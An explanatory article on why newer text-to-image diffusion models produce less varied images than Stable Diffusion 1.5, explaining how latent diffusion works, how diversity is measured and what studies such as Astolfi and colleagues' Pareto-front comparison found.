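# Diversity loss in newer text-to-image diffusion models and its effects on training with their images

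## How text-to-image diffusion models turn noise and a prompt into varied images

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description (the prompt). Most of the openly available ones since 2022 have been latent diffusion models. These start from random noise in a compressed representation of an image (the latent), remove the noise step by step, and decode the result into pixels. People mostly use them to make single pictures, but researchers also run them in bulk to produce training images for other vision systems. Those images have to vary in roughly the ways real photographs do. Newer models make better-looking pictures and follow the prompt more closely, but several studies have found that their pictures vary less than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022.

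### From noise to pixels

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder to turn a prompt such as "a goldfish" into an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design.

The autoencoder reduces the computation that diffusion requires. Its encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, and its decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Most of the bits in a digital image hold detail that people hardly notice, but a diffusion model that runs on pixels still has to process all of it. Rombach and colleagues put the compute needed to train the strongest pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 GPU-days. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers at each position, according to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*.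 A 512 × 512 colour picture therefore goes from 786,432 numbers to a 64 × 64 × 4 latent with 16,384.

To train the denoising network, the developer encodes a training image into a latent, adds random noise ε to it, and has the network guess that noise. The training error is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2$$

where z_t is the noisy latent, t says how much noise it contains, τ(y) is the encoded caption y of the training image, and ε_θ is the network's guess. For version 1.5, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists 595,000 further training steps on images that had passed a filter for aesthetic quality. In a tenth of cases the developers left the caption out, so that the network also learned to denoise without one. Guidance, a sampling technique that pushes each step further toward what the prompt asks for, relies on this.

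Generating the goldfish then takes four stages.

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Version 1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14, a network of 123 million parameters that reads at most 77 tokens.
2. The program draws 16,384 independent random numbers from a normal distribution. They form the starting latent, which at this point is pure noise. This starting noise is the seed. (Strictly, the seed is the integer from which the program computes the noise, and a user can set it to get the same noise again.)
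3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, and a sampling rule subtracts part of it. The program repeats this, commonly about 50 times. In version 1.5 the network is a U-Net, a convolutional design with 860 million parameters, by the count in the project's description on GitLink. The prompt enters through cross-attention: each position in the latent produces a query Q, each token produces a key K and a value V, and the position receives softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the key vectors. In other words, it receives a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by how well each token matches that position.
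4. The decoder turns the finished latent into a 512 × 512 picture in a single pass.

### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, describe image generation as Y = g(Z, p), where Z is the starting noise, p is the encoded prompt and Y is the image. They used a deterministic sampling rule, so the same Z and p always give the same image. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way, but the seed determines that noise too. Images from one model at fixed settings can therefore differ only if their seeds or prompts differ. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) names the same two sources of variation. It also shows that shifting the prompt's vectors can change an image's content while the wording and seed stay fixed, which is still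 a change in p.

The law of total variance separates the two. Describe each image by a list of numbers x, for example the features that an image-recognition network computes from it. Let x̄_p be the average of x over all seeds for prompt p, and x̄ the average over everything. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\big(\mathrm{Var}(x \mid p)\big) + \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\bar{x}_p\big)$$

where Var means the average squared distance from the mean. To derive it, write x − x̄ as (x − x̄_p) + (x̄_p − x̄), square, and average. The cross term vanishes because, for any one prompt, the deviations x − x̄_p average to zero. The first term on the right is the variation within a prompt, which comes from the seed. The second is the variation between prompts.

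Splitting the variance into within-prompt and between-prompt parts can reveal a loss of diversity that is easy to miss in the total. Suppose a single number describes each image, and two seeds give the values 2 and 4 for one prompt and 7 and 9 for another. The total variance is 7.25, of which 1 lies within prompts and 6.25 between them. If a model instead returns 3 and 3 for the first prompt and 8 and 8 for the second, changing the seed no longer has any effect, yet the total variance falls only about 14%, to 6.25.

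The first term captures per-prompt diversity, which is how much images from the same prompt differ when only the seed changes. Astolfi and colleagues measure it by the average similarity s between pairs of these images. If the features have unit length and the similarity is the cosine, the variance within the prompt is 1 − s, so a lower similarity means more diversity.

Overall diversity is how much of the variety of real images is covered by a set of images generated from many prompts. Both terms of the split contribute to it, but it differs from total variance because a set can spread widely and still miss kinds of picture that are common in reality. Measuring it usually takes a reference set of real photographs.

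How an experimenter divides the images between prompts and seeds determines which of the two contributes more variety. For their overall scores on one dataset, Astolfi and colleagues used 30,000 different captions with one image each. On another, they used almost the same number of images but only 162 short prompts, each naming an object and a world region, with 180 images per prompt. The captions supply much of the variety in the first set regardless of how much the model's images vary between seeds, while the seeds have to supply most of it in the second.

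Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, make the same separation using entropy, a measure of unpredictability, instead of variance: H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T), where X is the images and T is the prompts. H(X|T) is the unpredictability that remains in the images once the prompts are known, and I(X;T) is the information that images and prompts share. They compared two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird, both generated by OpenAI's DALL·E 3. One set showed many breeds under similar prompts. The other showed the same dog and bird in many different scenes, because the prompts asked for different scenes. Scores that ignore the prompts were higher for the second set, while the conditional scores were higher for the first.

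### How much the seed can change

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that the choice of seed strongly affects an image's style and layout. To characterise a seed's layout, the researchers combined the images it produced from 22 near-identical prompts, such as "a pale bowl" and "a round bowl".

Generating more images from one prompt eventually adds little variety, though. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) estimated how many seeds a prompt supports before this happens. For user-written prompts, it found 10 to 20 seeds for Google's Imagen and 100 to 200 for Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. The number also depended on the prompt's wording, including its length.

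*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) compared long prompts with versions cut to their first sentence or first three sentences, using six seeds for every version. The long prompts gave less diverse images in every model it evaluated. The paper explains this through entropy, because each extra detail rules out some images that the shorter prompt allowed. That holds on average, though a single odd detail could in principle widen the range. Part of the loss is what the user wanted, since a prompt that specifies a red bowl should not return blue ones. Low diversity for a prompt is a fault only when real pictures that fit the same prompt would vary more.

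The denoising process itself may also make seeds matter less than one would expect. In the first steps the latent is almost entirely noise, so the guess with the smallest expected error is the average of all the images that fit the prompt, which is the same for every seed. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) looked for this effect in Stable Diffusion 3, using 100 seeds per prompt. In one of the network's early blocks, the component that is constant across the image held 51.2% of the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values). This component was closely aligned across seeds, most strongly in the earliest steps, and the researchers argue that it determines how the image develops before the noise can make much difference. The averaging argument applies to any model trained to minimize this kind of error, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it cannot by itself explain a decline in diversity from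 older models to newer ones.

### The models, 2022 to 2026

Newer models still use the three-part design, though the parts have changed. MOSS-Image, an open model from October 2026, combines a 9-billion-parameter text encoder, a 5-billion-parameter denoiser and the autoencoder from FLUX.2, according to a promotional article, 中华网's *MOSS-Image 是什么* (2026). Since 2024 most denoisers have been transformers, the type of network behind language models. Most developers train them with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise to image. The limit on prompt length has grown from 77 tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 4,500 in Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0, as 第一财经's *AI进化速递* (2026) reported in July 2026.

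Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and Qwen (2025) announced Qwen-Image. movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) gives the launch date of FLUX.1, whose makers had earlier worked on latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) and *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) cover the newest models.

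| Model | Released | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | Starting point: 860M-parameter U-Net, CLIP text encoder, 512 × 512 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | New text encoder (OpenCLIP); more data and a looser adult-content filter than 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | Larger U-Net, two text encoders, 1024 × 1024 images |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | June and October 2024 | Transformer in place of the U-Net; three text encoders |
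| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | 12B transformer |
| Lumina 2 | Early 2025 | Text and image tokens pass through one transformer |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 20B transformer; long passages of legible text, precise editing |
| FLUX.2 | November 2025 | Generation and editing from several reference images |
| Z-Image | November 2025 | Lightweight family with a distilled "Turbo" version |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 7B; generation and editing in one open model |
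| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6B open model; draws on joint training with images, video and audio |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | One-megapixel image in three seconds |

Each row changes several things at once, usually including both the network and the training data, so the table can't show which change caused a fall in diversity from one row to the next. The open models of autumn 2026 are smaller than Qwen-Image or FLUX.1, so size has not grown steadily either. Several models now come in two versions, a slower base model and a fast student made by distillation. FLUX 3 Image Klein, for instance, takes 50 steps in its base version and 16 in its distilled one.

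Published comparisons lag behind model releases. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen generators, none newer than 2025. It also dates Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 2023, but Stability AI released that model on 7 December 2022, so its point is misplaced on any plot of results by year that uses the paper's dates.

### Why people train classifiers on generated images

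A classifier is a program that assigns images to categories. It normally learns from thousands of photographs that people have labelled by hand. Generated images don't need hand labelling, because the prompt, such as "goldfish", serves as the label. Adamkiewicz and colleagues give further reasons to train on generated images. Real images may be private, as medical ones often are, or too few, and collecting and annotating a large set is expensive. The prompt is not always an accurate label, since "crane" may produce the bird or the machine.

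When generated images are used to train a classifier, variety within a category matters as much as how any single image looks. If every generated goldfish is orange and in a glass bowl, the classifier can learn to rely on the bowl and then fail to recognize a goldfish in a pond.

Within a single category, variety also comes from both the seed and the prompt. Adamkiewicz and colleagues built training sets of 200 categories with 500 images each, using either class-name or caption prompts. With a class-name prompt, all 500 goldfish images come from the same words, so the seed accounts for every difference between them. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* found only 100 to 200 seeds useful even for Stable Diffusion XL, although a class name alone is less specific than the prompts in that study and may produce variety over more seeds. With a caption prompt, which describes a whole scene in detail,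 most of the variety comes from the words. These captions described real photographs from the training set, so, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues point out, the method requires data that someone short of images does not have.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse occurs when one model's outputs concentrate on a few of the possible results. For example, a model can return nearly the same goldfish for every seed, even if it was never trained on generated images.

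Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when successive models are each trained on the output of earlier ones. It takes at least two generations to appear and can reduce both the quality and the variety of the images.

Rombach and colleagues listed avoiding mode collapse as an advantage of diffusion models over generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before them. A GAN's generator learns to fool a second network and can succeed with a narrow range of convincing pictures. A diffusion model's training error is measured across all the images in the training set, so a network that ignored some kinds of picture would do worse on them. This training objective does not protect against a narrow training set or against changes developers make to the model after the main training run.

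## How the diversity of generated images is measured

Measuring the diversity of a set of images requires a way to measure how similar two images are. Comparing pixels does not work, because shifting a photograph by one pixel changes most of its pixel values while the picture looks the same. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh et al., 2020) describes the usual solution, in which a trained neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and the distances between these vectors approximate the differences a person would see.

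Some measures look only at how the generated images differ from one another. Others compare them with a reference set of real photographs.

| Measure | Needs real images? | Sign of more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | No | Lower score |
| Vendi score, RKE | No | Higher score |
| pass@k | No, but needs an automatic check | Curve keeps rising as k grows |
| FID | Yes | None; a lower score means a closer overall match |
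| Precision, density | Yes | None; they describe realism |
| Recall, coverage | Yes | Higher score |
| Image Retrieval Score | Yes | Higher score |
| Chamfer-Coverage | Yes | Lower score |

### The choice of features

Studies in this area often use four feature networks. Inception-v3 was trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. CLIP was trained to match images with captions. DINO and its successor DINOv2 were trained on images without labels. DreamSim combines DINO and CLIP networks and was trained on human judgements of similarity.

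The choice of feature extractor can reverse a result. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compared two fast ImageNet generators using the same distance formula, in which lower is better. Drifting-L did better than iMF-XL/2 with Inception features (1.24 against 1.48) but worse with DINOv2 features (213 against 139).

*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used nine networks to find the closest match for a real image among other real images. Five or more networks picked the same match for only 3.4% of ImageNet images. Even for those images, Inception picked the majority's match 74% of the time, DINOv2 93%, and data2vec less than 3%.

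Networks also differ in the kinds of variation they detect. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, found that Inception features were good at detecting sets of nearly identical images but worked poorly when the animal stayed the same and only the background changed. One response is *T-DIG* (2026), which uses a similarity measure that takes both the images and a text description of the aspect of interest, such as lighting or pose.

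People also judge diversity more accurately when told which attribute to compare. Albuquerque and colleagues showed annotators pairs of image sets and asked which set was more diverse. When the question named no attribute, annotators gave the expected answer 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight. Naming the attribute, for example the colour of the apples, raised this to 82.5% and 53.3%. Asking annotators to count the different colours first raised the figure for sets of eight to 77.9%. A claim that one model is "more diverse" than another is therefore incomplete unless it says how the images vary.

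### Measures that need no real images

The simplest measure is the average pairwise similarity s. For N images y₁, …, y_N from one prompt, with features f,

$$s = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos\big(f(y_i), f(y_j)\big)$$

Astolfi and colleagues compute it with DreamSim features and average the result over prompts.

Average pairwise dissimilarity becomes less informative as variety grows. Suppose similarity, s, is 1 for identical images and 0 for unrelated ones. If ten images form two unrelated groups of five identical images, 20 of the 45 pairs match, so the average dissimilarity (1 − s) is 0.56. Five groups of two give 0.89, and ten unrelated images give 1. Going from five kinds of image to ten raises the average by only 0.11.

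Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this compression, which they adapted from the way ecologists count species. Put the similarities between all n images into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n of K/n. These are never negative and add up to 1, like the shares of species in a population. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

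$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is an effective number of different images. The ten images above show how it behaves:

- If all ten are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. The entropy is 0 and the score is 1.
- Two groups of five identical images give two eigenvalues of ½. The entropy is log 2 and the score is 2.
- Ten unrelated images give ten eigenvalues of 1/10, and the score is 10.

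An uneven split lowers the score. A set with nine copies of one image and one copy of another scores exp(−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1), or about 1.38, although it contains two different images. A variant called RKE replaces the entropy with the inverse of the average squared similarity, which takes less computation.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on data in which they varied the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, and how far apart the categories were. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, on all three, and graph entropy did best overall. Their data were simulated points and texts, so the ranking may not apply to images.

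Albuquerque and colleagues also compared the Vendi score with their annotators' judgements of five text-to-image models. The score and the annotators agreed on which of two image sets was more diverse about 65% of the time. The comparison left out pairs that annotators had judged equally diverse, so guessing would agree with them 50% of the time. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of pairs with the widest gap between the two sets. A small difference in Vendi score between two models is therefore weak evidence that a person would notice any difference.

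**Sample size.** Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, proved that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the number of images grows. Small samples miss rare kinds of image, so they look less varied than their source. Suppose a source produces 1,000 unrelated kinds of image equally often. A sample of 1,000 images will repeat some kinds and miss others, and its Vendi score will be about 560. A sample of 10,000 will score about 950. With real photographs, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, the largest sample for which Farnia and colleagues could compute it exactly. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images.

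The same bias may affect the generators themselves, since a finite training set also under-represents its source. In support of this, Farnia and colleagues trained one generator on all, half and a tenth of ImageNet, and its output became less varied as the training set shrank.

Like total variance, a Vendi score over many prompts combines variation within prompts and variation between them, which can move in opposite directions. In Dombrowski and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet generators, DiT-XL/2 had the highest Vendi score (129) but one of the lowest values of recall (0.27), a measure of how much of the real images' range a model covers. MAR-H had a Vendi score of 81 and a recall of 0.72. A likely reason is that DiT-XL/2's images are very typical of their categories, which makes the thousand categories easier to tell apart. This raises the overall Vendi score even though the images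 within each category are more alike.

Measures without a reference also do not distinguish useful variety from defects. A model that produced a different kind of unusable image for every seed would score well on all of them, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the Vendi score with a measure of quality.

### Why FID cannot separate quality from diversity

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) has long been the most common score for image generators. It summarises the features of the real images by their mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r (how widely, and in which directions, they spread), does the same for the generated images, and computes

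$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and r and g stand for real and generated images. Suppose both kinds of image have mean 0 and the real images have standard deviation 2. A model with standard deviation 1 produces mostly typical images and misses the rest. A model with standard deviation 3 covers the real images but also produces many unlike any photograph. Both get an FID of 1, because the formula squares the difference in standard deviation and so doesn't distinguish too little spread from too much.

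A good FID does not establish broad coverage either. Vashist and colleagues computed the FID of sets of real ImageNet photographs against the full collection of 1.2 million. A set of 10,000, less than 1% of the collection, scored 4.13, which would be a strong result for a generator. Sets of 30,000 and 50,000 scored 1.37 and 0.85, so the score was almost inversely proportional to the number of images.

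Developers can also train a model directly to lower its FID. In the same paper, this cut one model's FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but raised the equivalent distance in DINOv2 features from 80 to 124.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

To separate realism from variety, researchers draw a ball around each image in feature space. Let x₁, …, x_N be the real images and y₁, …, y_M the generated ones. The ball around x_i has radius r_i, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. The ball around y_j has radius s_j, found the same way among the generated images. Then

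$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists i: \lVert y_j - x_i \rVert \le r_i\big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists j: \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert \le s_j\big]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of generated images that lie in some real image's ball. Recall is the share of real images that lie in some generated image's ball.

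Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage as replacements. Both use only the balls around real images:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i \rVert \le r_i\big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists j: \lVert y_j - x_i \rVert \le r_i\big]$$

Density is the average number of balls around real images that contain a generated image, divided by k, so it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

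A small example shows how the four measures behave. Ten real points lie at 0, 1, …, 9 on a line, and k = 1. Each point's nearest neighbour is 1 away, so the ball around each point has radius 1.

| Ten generated samples | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded between 4.4 and 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Spread out at 0.5, 1.5, …, 9.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
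| Nine between 4.4 and 4.6, one at 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Each crowded sample lies in the two balls around 4 and 5, so the density is 20/10 = 2.0, but only two of the ten real points have a sample nearby. Nine of the spread-out samples lie in two balls each and the one at 9.5 lies in one, so their density is 19/10 = 1.9, and every real point has a sample nearby. Density is nearly the same for the two sets and slightly higher for the crowded one. A model that produces only the most typical images can score well on density, so a high value is not evidence of variety.

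**Outliers.** The bottom row of the table shows the fault in recall that led Naeem and colleagues to replace it. The generated sample at 20 does not resemble any real point. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 4.6, so its ball has a radius of 15.4 and includes the real points from 5 to 9. This one sample raises recall from 0 to 0.5 but leaves coverage unchanged. Since generators produce odd images, recall can overstate how much of the variety in real images a model reproduces.

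Density has a related weakness when the reference set contains an outlier. If the example also had a real point at 20, that point's ball would reach back to 9. Ten samples at 15, far from any ordinary real point, would then have a density of 1.0. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) documents this effect with real images and limits the radii to counter it.

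If the generated images come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the distance from a generated image to a given real image is equally likely to take any rank among that real image's neighbour distances. The generated image therefore has a k/N chance of landing in the real image's ball, and summing over N balls and dividing by k gives an expected density of 1. Under the same assumption, a real image goes uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, real and generated together, are all real. In large sets of equal size this happens with probability 1/2^k, so expected coverage is 1 − 1/2^k, which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.97 for k = 5. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 images in each set.

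Coverage values are therefore hard to compare across papers. At k = 1, two random sets of ten points from one source have an average coverage of only 0.53, so the evenly spaced samples in the table score higher than a perfect generator usually would. Generating four images per real one instead of one also raises expected coverage at k = 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, without any change to the model. When Vashist and colleagues raised k from 1 to 3 for one fixed set of images, recall rose from 0.44 to 0.70 and coverage from 0.50 to 0.88.

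One nearby sample is enough to cover a real image, so a large set of generated images can have a coverage of 1.0 even if it is very uneven. In the example, 96 samples at 4.5 plus one each at 0.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5 reach that score. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a related failure in simulated data. As the spread of the generated points increased, coverage stayed at 1 and then dropped abruptly to 0.

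That paper also found that density was erratic and far from its expected value with 10,000 samples or fewer. Naeem and colleagues proved that the expected density is 1 at any sample size, so the finding probably reflects large swings between runs rather than a true bias. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), however, found that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

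Vashist and colleagues added increasing noise to 5,000 pictures until the damage was obvious, but coverage fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. The test is somewhat harsh on coverage, because each damaged picture was a copy of one in the reference set and so started at the centre of that picture's ball.

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) ran six pairs of such measures through simple artificial tests with known answers. Twelve of the tests checked whether the measures served their basic purpose on data not specific to tables. Recall and coverage each passed four of these, with only two in common. Coverage handled outliers and the loss of whole clusters. Recall missed the outlier but did better when the generator also produced clusters absent from the real data. No measure stabilized by 1,000 data points when the real and generated sets grew together.

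Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can help rank models but cannot show that a model is good in absolute terms. Their tests are artificial, so the results may not apply to photographs, but they argue that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones.

### Retrieval and distance in place of balls

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed the Image Retrieval Score (IRS), which has no k to choose. For each generated image, they find the most similar training image, then count how many different training images were matched. If a generator reproduced each of N training images with equal probability, n samples would include on average a share 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ of them, or about 63% when n = N. When a model's samples match fewer, they estimate the size of the pool of images it seems to draw from. Similarly, if 1,000 rolls of a die showed only ten different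 numbers, one would doubt that it had 1,000 sides.

Real photographs also fell well short of the expected share with every feature network that Dombrowski and colleagues tried. They call this the measurement gap. It means that the networks map different images to nearly the same features, so any measure built on them can understate variety. They correct for this by dividing a model's score by that of real images. For a generator of heart-ultrasound videos, the estimates were 12.3% for the generated frames and 86% for real ones, which gives an adjusted score of 14.3%.

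The measures were tested by removing one category after another from a set of real ImageNet images. IRS roughly followed the share of categories that remained and reached 100% when all were present. Recall levelled off at about 0.8, so even a complete set of real images appeared to lack a fifth of the variety. Coverage levelled off at 0.97, which is not necessarily a fault, because Naeem and colleagues' formula gives that value for a perfect match at k = 5. However, coverage also stayed much too high when few categories were left.

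Scattered low-quality output can raise IRS, because every image has a nearest training image, however little the two look alike. The adjusted version can also exceed 100%, which makes it hard to read as a share of the variety in real images. One of Dombrowski and colleagues' own models scored 151% on a collection of faces.

Vashist and colleagues instead drop the yes-or-no test and average the distances. Their Chamfer-Coverage is the mean distance from each real image to its nearest generated image:

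$$\text{Chamfer-Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_{j} \lVert f(x_i) - f(y_j) \rVert$$

In the example on the line, this distance is 0.5 for the spread-out samples and 2.4 for the crowded ones, if they extend to 4.4 and 4.6. In the noise experiment, damage that left coverage almost unchanged raised the distance steadily, from 31.4 to 35.0.

Vashist and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the distance shrinks as a set grows. With real ImageNet photographs, it fell from 10.57 for 10,000 images to 9.56 for 50,000, while recall stayed near 0.5. This makes sense for judging a training set, since more images cover more, but it is a drawback for judging a generator because the score then depends on how many images the experimenter made. The distance also has no fixed upper limit, so it can rank models but cannot show how close one is to complete coverage.

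### pass@k

Programmers testing code generators introduced pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, applied it to images. A program checks whether each image contains what the prompt asked for, such as a couch and a horse. If q is the chance that one image for a given prompt passes, then

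$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\big[1 - (1 - q)^k\big]$$

In practice q is unknown, so the experimenter makes n images per prompt, counts the c that pass, and estimates pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k images chosen at random from the n include at least one that passes. With four images, one of which passes, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

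Most benchmarks report only pass@1, which can hide differences that appear in the rest of the curve. For example, a narrow model might always succeed on 60% of prompts and always fail on the others, while a broader model succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Broader model | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

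The narrow model's curve is flat because each new seed produces the same mistake, while the broader model's curve keeps rising because its seeds produce different images, some of which are correct. Wang and colleagues used the points where such curves cross to study guidance and distillation.

A flat pass@k curve shows that failures repeat, which is not quite the same as a lack of variety. A model that returned the same perfect image for a prompt with every seed would have a pass@k of 1 at every k. Varied images can also all fail in the same way, for instance by leaving out the horse. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the distances between images in CLIP features.

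Mistakes by the checking program matter more as k grows. One checker wrongly passed 1 of 3,200 images paired with the wrong prompt. At that rate, a prompt the model never gets right would appear solved 7.7% of the time after 256 attempts. Requiring two successes instead of one moved the points where the curves crossed to at most double the original k. It changed the order of the models at large k in only one comparison, where the two models were nearly tied.

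## Evidence that newer models produce less varied images

In June 2024, Astolfi and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of variety across versions of Stable Diffusion. They tested versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and XL-Turbo, a fast model distilled from XL. Developers and academic groups have since scored many newer models, but mostly at a single setting each.

Raising the guidance scale makes most of these models follow the prompt more closely but usually makes their images less varied. A difference between two models at one setting may therefore come from the setting. Astolfi and colleagues ran each model at many settings and compared the best results each could reach.

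### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL-Turbo

The comparison uses Pareto fronts. Suppose setting A scores 0.95 on consistency (how well the images match the prompt) and 0.30 on diversity, B scores 0.85 and 0.45, and C scores 0.80 and 0.40. B beats C on both scores, so there is no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B beats the other on both. The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other setting beats on both scores, here A and B.

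Astolfi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL at six guidance scales from 1.01 to 12.5. XL-Turbo has no such setting. They also tried filtering, which means generating a batch of images for a prompt and keeping only the 10%, 20% or 50% that match the prompt best according to CLIP.

The prompts were captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A language model turned each caption into questions, such as whether there are two planes, and a second model answered them from the image to give a consistency score. Per-prompt diversity was measured by using DreamSim features to compare ten images for each of 5,000 captions. Recall measured overall diversity.

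Version 1.5 reached the highest per-prompt diversity and version 2.1 the highest recall. XL reached the best consistency, with at least 95% of the questions answered correctly, but at the low-diversity end of the front. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 made up the middle of the front, so no setting of XL offered more variety than they did at moderate levels of consistency. In the sample images, colours and backgrounds also varied less as image quality rose, for example with a caption about a dog with a Frisbee.

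XL-Turbo had the highest precision, which measures overall realism, but its lead over version 2.1 was small and its recall, which measures overall diversity, was far lower. On the per-prompt measures, it was slightly less realistic than XL and much less diverse. Astolfi and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the adversarial objective used in its distillation, which trains the model to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

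XL's overall scores are harder to interpret. It fell well short of the Pareto front for precision and recall. Astolfi and colleagues think this is because they ran it without its refiner, a second network that adds fine detail. Those scores use Inception features, which are sensitive to fine texture. With DreamSim features instead, XL was the most realistic model. Its per-prompt scores are therefore better evidence of lost variety than its recall.

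Recall's sensitivity to odd images might also favour the older versions. Astolfi and colleagues checked this by redrawing the fronts with density and coverage, and again with the Vendi score, and found no major difference. A more serious reservation is that images at the most diverse settings were often noisy and sometimes hard to connect with the prompt, so some of version 1.5's lead is unwanted variety.

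Overall diversity can be high even when per-prompt diversity is low. PerCo, a different kind of model in the same study, reconstructs a photograph from a heavily compressed code and a caption. It had the highest recall of the three models that take an image as input, because each reconstruction stays close to a real photograph. It also had the lowest per-prompt diversity, because changing the seed barely changes the reconstruction.

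### Differences between world regions

Astolfi and colleagues repeated the test on GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. The prompts named only an object and a region, so most of the variety had to come from the seed. They measured consistency only by whether the object appeared, and they changed only the guidance setting.

When diversity was measured by recall, version 1.5 was on the consistency–diversity front of every region. Version 2.1 appeared much less often and was absent from Europe's front. According to the summary of the results, version 1.5 was on every region's front for every pair of measures. The detailed results contain exceptions, but only on the fronts that compare realism with consistency. For example, XL-Turbo was the only model on the fronts for Europe and Southeast Asia when the researchers used per-prompt realism.

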